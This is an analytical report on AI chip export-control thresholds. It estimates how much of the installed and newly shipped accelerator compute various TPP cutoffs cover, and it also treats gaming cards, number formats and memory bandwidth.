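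The last row shows why Blackwell could make up a clear majority of Nvidia's installed base but less than half of the world's. A generation must account for well over half of new sales to reach half of the accumulated total quickly.

The time a generation holds most of the cumulative computing power therefore has three parts: the wait until its successor goes on sale, the months the successor takes to dominate new orders, and the time those orders take to exceed the older stock. Epoch found that older Nvidia generations tended to fall below half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. That fits Volta, which appeared in 2017 and lost its majority in mid-2021. Ampere first shipped in June 2020 and had fallen to 47% by the first quarter of 2024, about three and three-quarter years later.

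Hopper lasted a shorter time. Nvidia was shipping H100s by October 2022, and the generation fell below half of Nvidia's total in the third quarter of 2025, just under three years later. Some of the difference arises from counting chips when Nvidia sold them rather than when they began operating. Adding Epoch's three-month delay brings Hopper's time to about three and a quarter years.

Most of the remaining difference arises because new chip generations now replace old ones faster. The A100 followed the first Volta chips by three years, the H100 followed the A100 by a little over two, and Blackwell arrived about two years after the H100. Blackwell also took over unusually quickly, supplying 77% of Nvidia's new computing power in its first full quarter. Four years therefore describes two product cycles, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as a constant.

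If all of Nvidia's 2026 sales were Blackwell chips and the company kept about 65% of the market, Blackwell would make up about 85% of its installed base by the end of the year. Rubin sales will make the actual share lower. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecasts that Blackwell will account for over 70% of Nvidia's 2026 units and Hopper for 7%, which leaves at most 23% for Rubin and everything else. Rubin's share of computing power would be larger than its share of units because each chip is faster. If Rubin takes over most new orders in early 2027 and growth continues, Blackwell should lose its majority around the end of that year, again after about three years.

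### Fixed cutoffs and the installed base

A cutoff of 4,800 TPP is 96% of the A100's performance, 30% of the H100's and 12% of Blackwell's. Performance per chip grows about 1.6-fold a year, so a fixed cutoff falls by half as a share of new chips' performance roughly every 18 months.

The share of new shipments covered by a fixed performance cutoff typically stays near zero while every best-selling chip is slower, jumps when a flagship passes the cutoff, and approaches 100% as makers retire slower products. The 21,000 TPP cutoff has gone through most of this cycle. It covered no new shipments in 2023 and about 66% in 2025, and is projected to cover 86% to 92% in 2026.

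Coverage doesn't rise automatically, because a new chip can be slower than an old one. Google's v5e and Nvidia's H20 came out after the A100 but have a lower TPP. At the H100's level, coverage stayed between 70% and 78% from 2023 to 2025, as Google, Amazon and Huawei released large numbers of chips just below it. To predict a cutoff's future coverage, a regulator needs to know when chipmakers will discontinue the products below it, which can't be worked out from the average rate of progress.

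The installed base changes more slowly, since each year's shipments add to everything delivered before. The table shows the share of all tracked compute shipped since the start of 2022 that was at or above each cutoff. The 2026 row assumes shipments of 33 million H100-equivalents and the coverage ranges projected earlier.

| End of year | 4,800 TPP | 15,800 TPP | 21,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95% | 14% | 0% |
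| 2023 | 87% | 66% | 0% |
| 2024 | 88% | 69% | 8% |
| 2025 | 95% | 73% | 47% |
| 2026, projected | 98% | 83–88% | 71–75% |

At 21,000 TPP, coverage of new shipments passed 50% in the first quarter of 2025. Coverage of the installed base was still below 50% at the end of 2025 and probably passed it in early 2026, a lag of about a year.

A rule on chips already in use would therefore need a lower cutoff than a rule on newly shipped chips to cover the same share of computing power. Covering 90% of the computing power Epoch counted at the end of 2025 would have required a cutoff of about 10,000 TPP or lower, which would have included Amazon's Trainium2. For chips shipped in the last quarter of that year, a cutoff of 14,000 TPP would have covered 90%.

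The uncovered share of the base can also shrink while the uncovered amount of computing power grows. Chips below 21,000 TPP provided about 10.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That should reach 13.6 million to 15.4 million by the end of 2026, because makers are still selling slower chips and owners are keeping their old ones.

Retirements have changed the distribution very little so far. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 by the end of 2025, the total would have fallen by only about 1.4%. Retirements will matter more when the many chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 reach the end of their lives, particularly if sales growth has slowed by then.

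### Concentration near the flagship

A fixed cutoff compares chips from every year with the same performance threshold. Comparing each year's chips with that year's flagship instead shows whether the market has become more or less concentrated at the top. The table uses the H100 as the flagship for 2023 and 2024, and the rack version of Blackwell, at 40,000 TPP, for 2025 and 2026.

| Share of new computing power in chips with at least | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, rough range |
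|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the flagship's performance | 88% | 88% | 98% | 97% or more |
| A third | 79% | 88% | 89% | 91–98% |
| Half | 78% | 80% | 69% | 87–97% |
| Three-quarters | 78% | 76% | 66% | 86–92% |

By the half-flagship measure, concentration fell by about 11 percentage points in 2025. The flagship had become 2.5 times as fast, so some large product lines fell below half its performance. Google's v6e, with 37% of Blackwell's performance, accounted for 15% of the year's computing power. The H100 and H200, with 40% of Blackwell's performance, supplied 5%, and the Trainium2 supplied another 5%.

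Whether concentration fell from 2024 to 2025 depends on the fraction chosen. With a cutoff at a third of the flagship's performance, the v6e and H100 both count, and concentration was about the same in both years. With a cutoff at a quarter, it rose by 10 points. Several products are also only slightly above the cutoff of one half. AMD's MI300X and MI325X have 52% of Blackwell's performance, and Amazon's Trainium3 is above the cutoff by less than one percentage point. The 2026 range is so wide because the low end assumes that Amazon shipped only the Trainium2, while the high end assumes that it shipped only the Trainium3.

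Another difficulty is deciding when a new chip becomes the flagship, because this choice strongly affects the figures for changeover years. In 2022, when Nvidia had just begun to ship the H100, 99% of the computing power sold was in chips with at least half the performance of an A100, but only 14% was in chips with at least half that of an H100. For 2024, using the B200 instead of the H100 as the reference lowers the share from 80% to 18%.

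Quarterly figures avoid some of the problem. The next table compares the H100's first full year with Blackwell's, in each case counting chips with at least half the new flagship's performance.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, relative to the H100 | 55% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| 2025, relative to Blackwell | 57% | 60% | 69% | 83% |

Both years started and ended at nearly the same level. Blackwell's year has a lower average because its middle quarters were slower, mostly because of Google's large deliveries of the v6e. This suggests that concentration near the flagship follows a fairly regular cycle, though two generations are a very small sample.

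### Testing the 2025 drop

The drop in the half-flagship share from 2024 to 2025 is larger than the likely errors in the sales estimates. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for most chips in each quarter. If the errors for each chip run in the same direction all year and are independent of the errors for other chips, these intervals imply a share of roughly 77% to 83% for 2024 and 65% to 73% for 2025. The 2025 share would match the 2024 share only if Epoch had overestimated the computing power of all the slower chips by a factor of 1.8.

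Nvidia's own count of Blackwell chips includes 460,000 that are missing from Epoch's estimate. Adding them would raise the 2025 share from 69% to about 72%, making the drop from 2024 smaller but not eliminating it. The ranges for 2024 and 2025 would overlap only if correcting nearly every other estimate for those years also reduced the drop.

The comparison with 2023 is much weaker, because the data for that year include only Nvidia and Google. For those two companies alone, the half-flagship share was 78% in 2023, 83% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Most of the apparent fall since 2023 therefore comes from adding Amazon and Huawei to the data, and the remaining three-point fall is well within the range of error.

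These swings would make coverage unstable under a rule that set its cutoff at half the performance of the current flagship. If a regulator had replaced the H100 with Blackwell as the reference on 1 January 2025, the cutoff would have risen from about 7,900 to 20,000 TPP, and coverage of that quarter's shipments would have fallen from 95% to 57%. Coverage would not have risen back above 80% until the end of the year.

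Making the same switch later, at the start of October, would have reduced the drop in coverage. Coverage of the next quarter's shipments would have been 83%, compared with about 99% under the old cutoff. A regulator could also phase in the new cutoff or set it at a lower fraction of the flagship's performance. A cutoff at a quarter of that performance would have kept coverage between 88% and 98% every year, but it would also have covered many more chips.

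### What a small remainder could train

Even a small uncovered share can be a large amount of computing power. One percent of the computing power shipped in 2025 is about 136,000 H100-equivalents. Chips below 4,800 TPP provided about 127,000, or 0.9% of that year's total. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The size of the training run that a group of chips could support is:

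Total FLOP = H100-equivalents × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that a training run achieves, assumed here to be 35%. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so for the chips below 4,800 TPP:

127,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ = about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

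Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the most of any model with a public estimate. The exempt chips from 2025 could have done about 70% of that computation in three months. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

The same assumptions give these totals for other groups of chips:

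| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4,800 TPP, shipped in 2025 | 127,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 |
| All H20s sold in 2024 and 2025 | 224,000 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 |
| 1% of projected 2026 shipments | 330,000 | 8.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 |
| Below 4,800 TPP, shipped from 2022 to 2025 | 950,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 |

Utilisation and number format make a big difference. If slow connections between chips cut utilisation to 20%, the first figure drops to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer could train entirely with 8-bit numbers at 35% utilisation, the original figure would double to nearly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

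To use these totals in full, one developer would also have to control all the chips and make them work together, which would be very hard. The 127,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 are about 740,000 chips of three incompatible designs, belonging to Google and many Chinese companies. The largest system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Google and Amazon own almost three-quarters of the 950,000 H100-equivalents in the last row, and both have plenty of faster chips to train on.

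The H20s are the more realistic concern for an export rule. Chinese customers received about 1.5 million of them, all with the same design and full-speed connections. No single buyer held them all, but a developer with a third of them could reach 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Grok-3 was the first model to pass half that level, 10²⁶ FLOP.

A constant percentage also represents more computing power each year. One percent of new shipments was about 2,800 H100-equivalents in 2022 and should be about 330,000 in 2026. A regulator who accepts a 1% gap because it's negligible today would need to check it again a year later, when the same gap is likely to contain 2.5 times as much computing power.

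The gap has been shrinking relative to the frontier, though. Epoch finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as recent chip shipments. A year of such growth after Grok 4 would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the chips below 4,800 TPP from 2025 could do only about 14% of that in 90 days. Whether the gap is small enough to ignore therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. A gap that grows with the market is tolerable if the rule is meant to keep a country from matching the newest models, but it becomes more serious every year if the rule is meant to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of computation.

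## Gaming cards and other chips missing from the counts

Gaming graphics cards account for a large share of the world's theoretical AI computing power, but Epoch AI's sales estimates leave them out. Adding the desktop cards sold in 2025 would lower that year's coverage at 4,800 TPP from 99% to about 74%. For 2024, it would fall from 88% to about 59%. Most of these cards are poor substitutes for data-centre accelerators because they have little memory and slow connections. Adding only the cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory would hardly change coverage.

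### Smaller makers and lower-grade data-centre cards

Epoch AI tracks the main accelerators that six companies design for data centres. It leaves out accelerators from smaller makers, graphics cards for games and design work, chips for cars and robots, and the processors in PCs and phones.

Epoch's H100 figures also include revenue from the L40S, a faster version of the L40. The L40S uses the same silicon as the RTX 4090 gaming card. Its TPP is about 5,900, so counting its sales as H100 sales overstates coverage at the H100's level but not at a TPP of 4,800.

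Epoch thinks the smaller makers hold less than 10% of the world's stock of AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into each company, on supplies of memory and packaging, and on the expectation that any maker as large as AMD would be well known. The few public figures suggest a share well below 10%:

| Maker | Public figure | Rough H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips deployed by March 2026, mostly older versions | 100,000, if 500,000 chips average a fifth of an H100 |
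| Intel | Target of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 | 200,000 to 250,000 if Intel met the target |
| Groq | Expected revenue of $500 million in 2025 | 19,000 at the H100's price |

Intel probably missed its target, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025. Even if it had met the target, the three makers together would add less than 2% to the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts. Microsoft's Maia and chips from the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova could add more, but there is little public information about their volumes.

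If the missing makers supplied 10% of all computing power in 2025, coverage at 4,800 TPP would be 89% if all their chips were below that threshold and 99% if all were above it. At the H100's level, where coverage was about 74% in the newer fourth-quarter data, it would be between 67% and 77%. Gaming cards have a larger effect.

### Revenue share and computing share

Epoch justifies ignoring gaming cards mainly by pointing to revenue. Data centres have brought in close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, so Epoch concludes that the company's other businesses are much smaller. Their chips are also less suitable for AI.

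Data-centre products brought in $193.7 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue, or 89.7%, in the fiscal year to January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* (2026). Gaming brought in $16.0 billion, professional graphics $3.2 billion and automotive chips $2.3 billion.

But a dollar buys far more peak computing power in a gaming card. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5080, the two fastest cards in Nvidia's current gaming range, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999 and $999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Using the 8-bit rates that Nvidia publishes for them, the prices work out as follows:

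| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 0.23 | $4,400 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 0.42 | $4,700 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| B200 | $37,200 | 2.5 | $14,900 |
| H100 | $26,000 | 1.0 | $26,000 |

By this measure, gaming cards cost a third as much per operation as the B200 and less than a fifth as much as the H100. That is about what Google pays per operation for the TPU v6e, even though the card prices include a retailer's margin.

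The comparison also understates the computing power behind each dollar of Nvidia's gaming revenue. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to other companies, which add memory, a circuit board and a cooler, and the retail price includes the cost of those parts.

### Counting the cards

Card shipments give a more direct estimate than revenue. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, counted 34.7 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia as GPU shipments rise slightly*, 2025). Of these, 30.2 million used Nvidia chips and 4.4 million used AMD chips. The total rose to 44.3 million in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share*, 2026).

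Estimating the average card's speed is harder, because these counts don't separate sales by model. For 2024, the high estimate assumes that the average card matched an RTX 4070, a mid-range card with 0.12 H100-equivalents. The low estimate assumes half that, since many buyers choose cheaper models.

The high estimate for 2025 is based partly on prices. Jon Peddie Research (2025) valued the desktop card market at $8.8 billion in the third quarter, when makers shipped 12.0 million cards, for an average of about $730 each. At the price per operation of an RTX 5080 or 5090, $730 buys about 0.16 H100-equivalents. The low estimate is 0.08 H100-equivalents per card, which matches the performance of the RTX 3070 from 2020. The central estimate for both years is the midpoint between the low and high estimates.

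| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards shipped | 34.7 million | 44.3 million |
| H100-equivalents per card, central (range) | 0.09 (0.06–0.12) | 0.12 (0.08–0.16) |
| Gaming total, H100-equivalents | 3.1 million (2.1–4.2 million) | 5.3 million (3.5–7.1 million) |
| Tracked compute, H100-equivalents | 5.2 million | 13.6 million |
| Gaming share of the combined total | 38% (29–45%) | 28% (21–34%) |

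Nvidia's gaming revenue provides a rough check, though it also includes laptop chips. Dividing the $16.0 billion from fiscal 2026 by retail prices of $4,400 to $4,700 per H100-equivalent gives 3.4 million to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, near the bottom of the range for 2025. This estimate should be low because retail prices are higher than what Nvidia receives. At the third quarter's average price, customers spent about $32 billion on desktop cards in 2025, twice Nvidia's gaming revenue.

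The tracked totals are better supported. They imply that 2.6 times as much AI computing power shipped in 2025 as in 2024, close to the 2.7-fold increase in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Revenue is therefore a misleading guide to computing power here. In fiscal 2026, gaming made up 9% of Nvidia's combined revenue from gaming and data-centre computing hardware. But if 95% of the desktop cards sold in 2025 had Nvidia chips, those Nvidia cards provided 27% to 43% of the peak computing power in the company's cards and accelerators. At the central estimate, one year's gaming cards had slightly more peak computing power than all the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025, which Epoch puts at roughly 5 million H100-equivalents.

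### Coverage with gaming cards included

Two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, are above 4,800 TPP, but neither Nvidia nor Jon Peddie Research gives a number for them. The recalculated coverage figures below assume that they made up 3% of desktop cards, or about 1.0 million RTX 4090s in 2024 and 1.3 million RTX 5090s in 2025. Each extra percentage point in that share would raise coverage at 4,800 TPP by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

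| Cutoff | Year | Tracked compute only | With gaming cards, central | With gaming cards, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP | 2024 | 88% | 59% | 52–68% |
| 4,800 TPP | 2025 | 99% | 74% | 68–82% |
| 15,800 TPP (H100) | 2024 | 70% | 44% | 39–50% |
| 15,800 TPP (H100) | 2025 | 74% | 53% | 49–59% |

These ranges are wider than the errors in the tracked data. For 2025, including gaming cards in the total changes coverage at 4,800 TPP by 17 to 31 percentage points, more than any uncertainty about Nvidia's prices or product mix does.

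The effect was much larger in earlier years. Makers shipped nearly 38 million desktop cards in 2022. If the average card was only half as fast as an RTX 3070, they totaled about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, five times the tracked total. Including them would reduce 2022 coverage at 4,800 TPP from 95% to about 15%.

Gaming cards' share of computing power is shrinking quickly because accelerator sales are growing much faster. Peddie (2026), in *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter*, expects the PC and graphics card market to decline almost 10% in 2026 because of memory prices and tariffs. That would mean about 40 million cards, which at 2025's average performance would provide 3.2 million to 6.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with a projected 33 million from tracked chips. Including these cards would lower coverage at 4,800 TPP from more than 99% to between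 85% and 92%.

Such an estimate can no longer be checked against Nvidia's gaming revenue. In April 2026, the company merged its four segments outside data centres into one, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026). PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs* explains that gaming chips are now in the same total as workstation, automotive and robotics products.

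### Laptops, workstations, cars and phones

Counting laptop graphics chips would lower coverage further. Peddie (2026), in *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter*, forecasts that 25% of PCs will have a separate graphics chip within five years. If that share already applied to the 262.7 million PCs shipped in 2024, about 66 million of them had one. Subtracting the desktop cards leaves about 31 million chips in laptops. If these averaged half the performance of the desktop cards, they would add 1.4 million H100-equivalents and reduce that year's coverage at 4,800 TPP from 59% to about 51%.

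Professional and automotive chips matter less than gaming cards. Nvidia's professional graphics revenue was $3.2 billion, up from the $1.9 billion it reported for the year before. That $3.2 billion would buy about 120,000 H100-equivalents at the H100's price per unit of computing power, or 730,000 at the RTX 5080's. The same calculation for automotive chips gives 90,000 to 530,000.

Adding up peak operations eventually stops being informative, as PCs and phones show. The PC count above comes from *More than 251 million GPUs shipped in 2024, according to new research* (Shilov, 2025). If each of those PCs could do 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second without a separate graphics chip, together they would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute tracked for 2024. A billion phones with the same speed would have 5 million, almost as much as all the accelerators tracked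 for that year.

Epoch dismisses these devices with another revenue comparison. The world spent about $800 billion on all semiconductors in 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre business alone earned about $200 billion. This comparison has the same weakness as the gaming one. Epoch's other argument, that consumer processors are much less suited to AI work, is stronger. Anyone calculating a coverage figure therefore needs some test of usefulness to decide which chips to include in the total.

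### The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090

Nvidia's specifications put only the top gaming card of each of the last two generations above the 4,800 line:

| | TPP | Memory, gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 16 |
| RTX 4080 | 3,119 | 16 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,812 | 16 |
| RTX 3090 | 2,278 | 24 |
| RTX 5070 | 1,975 | 12 |
| RTX 4070 | 1,866 | 12 |
| RTX 3070 | 1,300 | 8 |

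These figures use the dense rates. Nvidia also lists doubled rates for matrices with many zeros, and mistakenly using those would put the RTX 5080, 4080 and 5070 Ti above the line as well.

The RTX 4090 exceeds 4,800 TPP by 10%, a small enough margin that Nvidia could get below that level by making the card slightly slower. It has sold slower versions of both top cards in China, the RTX 4090 D and RTX 5090 D, with TPPs just below 4,800.

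Raising the cutoff to 7,000 TPP would exempt all the gaming cards in the table. It would exempt little of the tracked compute sold in 2025, because very little of that compute was between 4,800 and 10,000 TPP.

Gaming cards will keep getting faster, though not at a steady rate. The RTX 4090 was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090, while the RTX 5090 is 27% faster than the 4090. Similarly, the RTX 4080 was 64% faster than the RTX 3080, while the RTX 5080 is 15% faster than the 4080. The 5080's successor would need to be a third faster than the 5080 to cross 4,800 TPP.

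### Memory, connections and arithmetic

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes. It fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 but requires three RTX 5090s or six RTX 5070s.

Training takes much more memory, because the chips also store corrections to the weights and running averages of those corrections. A common method uses about 16 bytes for each weight, so a model with 10 billion weights needs 160 gigabytes. Holding that much takes two H100s, five RTX 5090s or fourteen RTX 5070s, and the intermediate results of each calculation need additional memory.

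Those chips also have to exchange data. Suppose each group of chips must send 20 gigabytes of corrections, two bytes per weight, after every training step. The time for one transfer depends on the connection:

| Connection | Gigabytes a second, each way | Time to send 20 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink between H100s | 450 | 0.04 seconds |
| PCI Express 5.0, the RTX 5090's connection | about 64 | 0.3 seconds |
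| One-gigabit home internet | 0.125 | 160 seconds |

Gaming cards in the same computer can train a model together, but cards in different homes would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from each other. Nvidia's gaming cards also reach their fastest 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point rates only when they add up results with 16-bit precision. Training usually needs 32-bit sums, which halve the rate on these cards but don't slow the H100.

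Halving the gaming total to reflect this would raise coverage at 4,800 TPP from 74% to about 85% in 2025, and from 59% to about 70% in 2024. Counting only gaming cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory would raise it more, to 99% in 2025 and 89% in 2024, assuming the RTX 4090 and 5090 are the only such cards sold in large numbers. These figures are almost exactly the same as those for tracked compute alone, because the cards with enough memory are also the ones above 4,800 TPP.

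Scattered ownership makes large training runs even harder. An RTX 5090 does about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 32-bit sums. At 35% utilisation, which is generous for cards with slow connections, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 175,000 cards. That many would be 13% of assumed 2025 sales and cost $350 million at the launch price. At 575 watts each, the cards alone would draw about 100 megawatts, so they would be hard to hide. Leaving them in people's homes would avoid a large site but bring back the communication problem.

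### Where consumer cards can still matter

Running a trained model is easier to spread over many cards than training is, because each card can answer different users without exchanging data with the others. A model with 25 billion weights takes 25 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which fits on an RTX 5090. The card must read all the weights once to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Its memory can deliver 1,792 gigabytes a second, so it can produce up to about 70 tokens a second for one user, faster than most people read. It can produce more tokens in total when it serves several users at once, because each read of the weights then serves all of them.

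Methods that need less communication also weaken the case for ignoring these cards in training. Each group of chips can train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In the example above, if a step takes 10 seconds and the groups exchange data every 500 steps, a 160-second transfer adds only 3% to the total time. Each group still needs enough memory for the whole model, so a typical gaming PC with one card couldn't help train that 10-billion-weight model unless the model were split further.

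Price is one reason to use gaming cards for AI. Ten thousand RTX 5090s have the peak rate of about 4,200 H100s and cost $20 million at the launch price, while that many H100s cost about $110 million. The saving is smaller after paying for extra computers, power and engineering, and it could disappear for training because the gaming cards are slower at 32-bit sums. But a buyer who can't legally get an H100 has to compare the RTX 5090 with whatever else is available.

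There is less reason to leave workstation cards out of the counts than gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same silicon as the RTX 5090 but has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*. That is more than an H100 has. Its 188 active processing blocks, compared with the RTX 5090's 170, give it a TPP of about 7,400 at the same clock speed. If a rule exempted gaming cards because of their small memories, that reason would not apply to this card, but a cutoff of 10,000 TPP would still exclude it.

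### How many devices a lower cutoff would reach

A cutoff of 4,800 TPP covers relatively few consumer devices. In 2025, it would have covered 8.9 million accelerators and about 1.3 million gaming cards, assuming top cards made up 3% of sales, or 2.2 million gaming cards if they made up 5%. Including gaming cards would thus raise the number of chips under the rule by about 15% to 25%.

Lower thresholds would affect many more buyers. A threshold of 3,000 TPP would add the RTX 4080 and 5080, and a threshold of 1,800 would also add the RTX 4070 and 5070, which are priced for ordinary players. A rule covering every desktop card sold in 2025 and every accelerator would apply to about 54 million chips, more than five times as many as a rule covering only accelerators.

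The "tens of millions" in one industry objection to the first US chip rule is a similar number, but it included many kinds of components, software and technologies, so it can't be compared directly with card sales. Gaming cards alone would reach tens of millions a year only if the cutoff were well below 4,800 TPP, low enough to include most mainstream models.

A rule on chips already in use would affect far more people than one on new sales. Makers shipped about 148 million desktop cards from 2022 to 2025, and Peddie forecasts that 172 million will be in use within about five years. Registering these cards would involve millions of households, most of which use them only to play games.

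## How the choice of performance measure changes the result

Coverage also depends on how the calculation rates each chip. The figures so far mostly use peak 8-bit arithmetic performance, which is a poor guide to how fast a chip does some kinds of AI work. Weighting chips by memory bandwidth instead raises the share of 2024 shipments below 4,800 TPP from 12% to about 26%, mostly because of Nvidia's H20, but has little effect on the 2025 figures. Rating each piece of silicon in a chip separately would reduce 2025 coverage at a threshold of twice the H100's performance from 66% to zero.

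### Number formats

Epoch AI rates chips by their 8-bit performance because it understands that developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run AI models, and that the major labs also train with them. Using another number format would usually give the same ranking. The table shows the exceptions, based on makers' specifications, and includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory.

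| Relative to an H100 | 8-bit operations | TPP, best format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| MI250X | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

AMD's MI250X is above 4,800 TPP only at 16 bits. Nvidia's B300 gains from a shorter format. It does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but three times as many at 4 bits instead of the usual twice:

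8-bit: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 TPP

4-bit: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

Which Blackwell chip is the better buy depends on the number format. Measured by TPP, Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on the B300 in late 2025 bought 2.33 times as much performance as one spent on the H100, compared with 1.76 times for the B200. At 8 bits, the B300's figure would be about 1.55, because it costs more than the B200 and is no faster. The 2.33 figure is justified only for developers whose models work well with 4-bit numbers.

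Counting the B300 at its 4-bit rate raises the computing power shipped in 2025 from 13.6 million to about 15.6 million H100-equivalents, and coverage at 21,000 TPP from 66% to about 70%. The effect would be much larger for a cutoff of 50,000 TPP, which no chip sold in volume that year reached at 8 bits. The B300 reaches it at its 4-bit rate and would account for about 37% of the total.

Measuring performance in longer number formats can push the newest chips down the ranking. Nvidia gave the B300 very little capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI seldom does. The chip does about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, 2% of the H100's rate. It would take about 1,500 H100s, or more than 75,000 B300s, to reach the 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second that defined a supercomputer in the 2022 US rule.

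### Why memory bandwidth matters

Inference, or running a trained model, has two stages. The chip first processes the user's prompt, handling many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It then writes the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory for each one. With few users, the arithmetic units spend most of this second stage waiting for data.

The H20 is much slower than an H100 at the first stage and slightly faster at the second. Take a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, which needs about 140 billion operations per token, and a prompt of 10,000 tokens:

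| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Time to process the prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Writing speed for one user, tokens a second | 48 | 57 |

These are theoretical limits that leave out the work of looking back over earlier text. On these figures, the H20 finishes before the H100 if the answer is longer than about 1,200 tokens, even though its peak arithmetic speed is less than a sixth as high.

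The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once, because each extra user adds arithmetic but not another read of the weights. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and about 295 on an H100, so the H100 can serve far more users with each read.

Long conversations make memory bandwidth more important again. The chip stores intermediate results, known as the KV cache, for all the text so far and reads them back for each new token. Users with different conversations can't share these results, so adding users adds memory traffic as well as arithmetic.

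US officials have acted on this weakness in TPP. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that a new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 was below every published performance cutoff at the time.

### Shipments weighted by bandwidth

The next table shows how coverage changes when each chip is weighted by its memory bandwidth and the cutoff stays at 4,800 TPP. It combines Epoch AI's unit estimates with manufacturers' specifications.

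| 2024 shipments | Share of operations | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 3% | 17% |
| TPU v5e | 6% | 5% |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | 4% | 4% |
| All below 4,800 TPP | 12% | 26% |
| All at or above 4,800 TPP | 88% | 74% |

Almost all of the increase comes from the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market without weakening its memory. The H20 makes up a sixth of the world's 2024 supply by bandwidth but only a minor part by operations. Google's and Amazon's slower chips have about the same share by either measure, because both their bandwidth and their computing speed are low.

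The calculation counts every H100 and H200 as an H100 because Epoch combines their sales. If half of these chips were H200s, the share below the cutoff would be 24%. It would also be 24% if Amazon received 200,000 older chips instead of 1 million.

The same method gives these results for other cutoffs:

| Coverage | 2024, operations | 2024, bandwidth | 2025, operations | 2025, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
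| 4,800 TPP | 88% | 74% | 99% | 95% |
| 15,800 TPP | 70% | 55% | 74% | 73% |
| 21,000 TPP | 10% | 7% | 66% | 64% |

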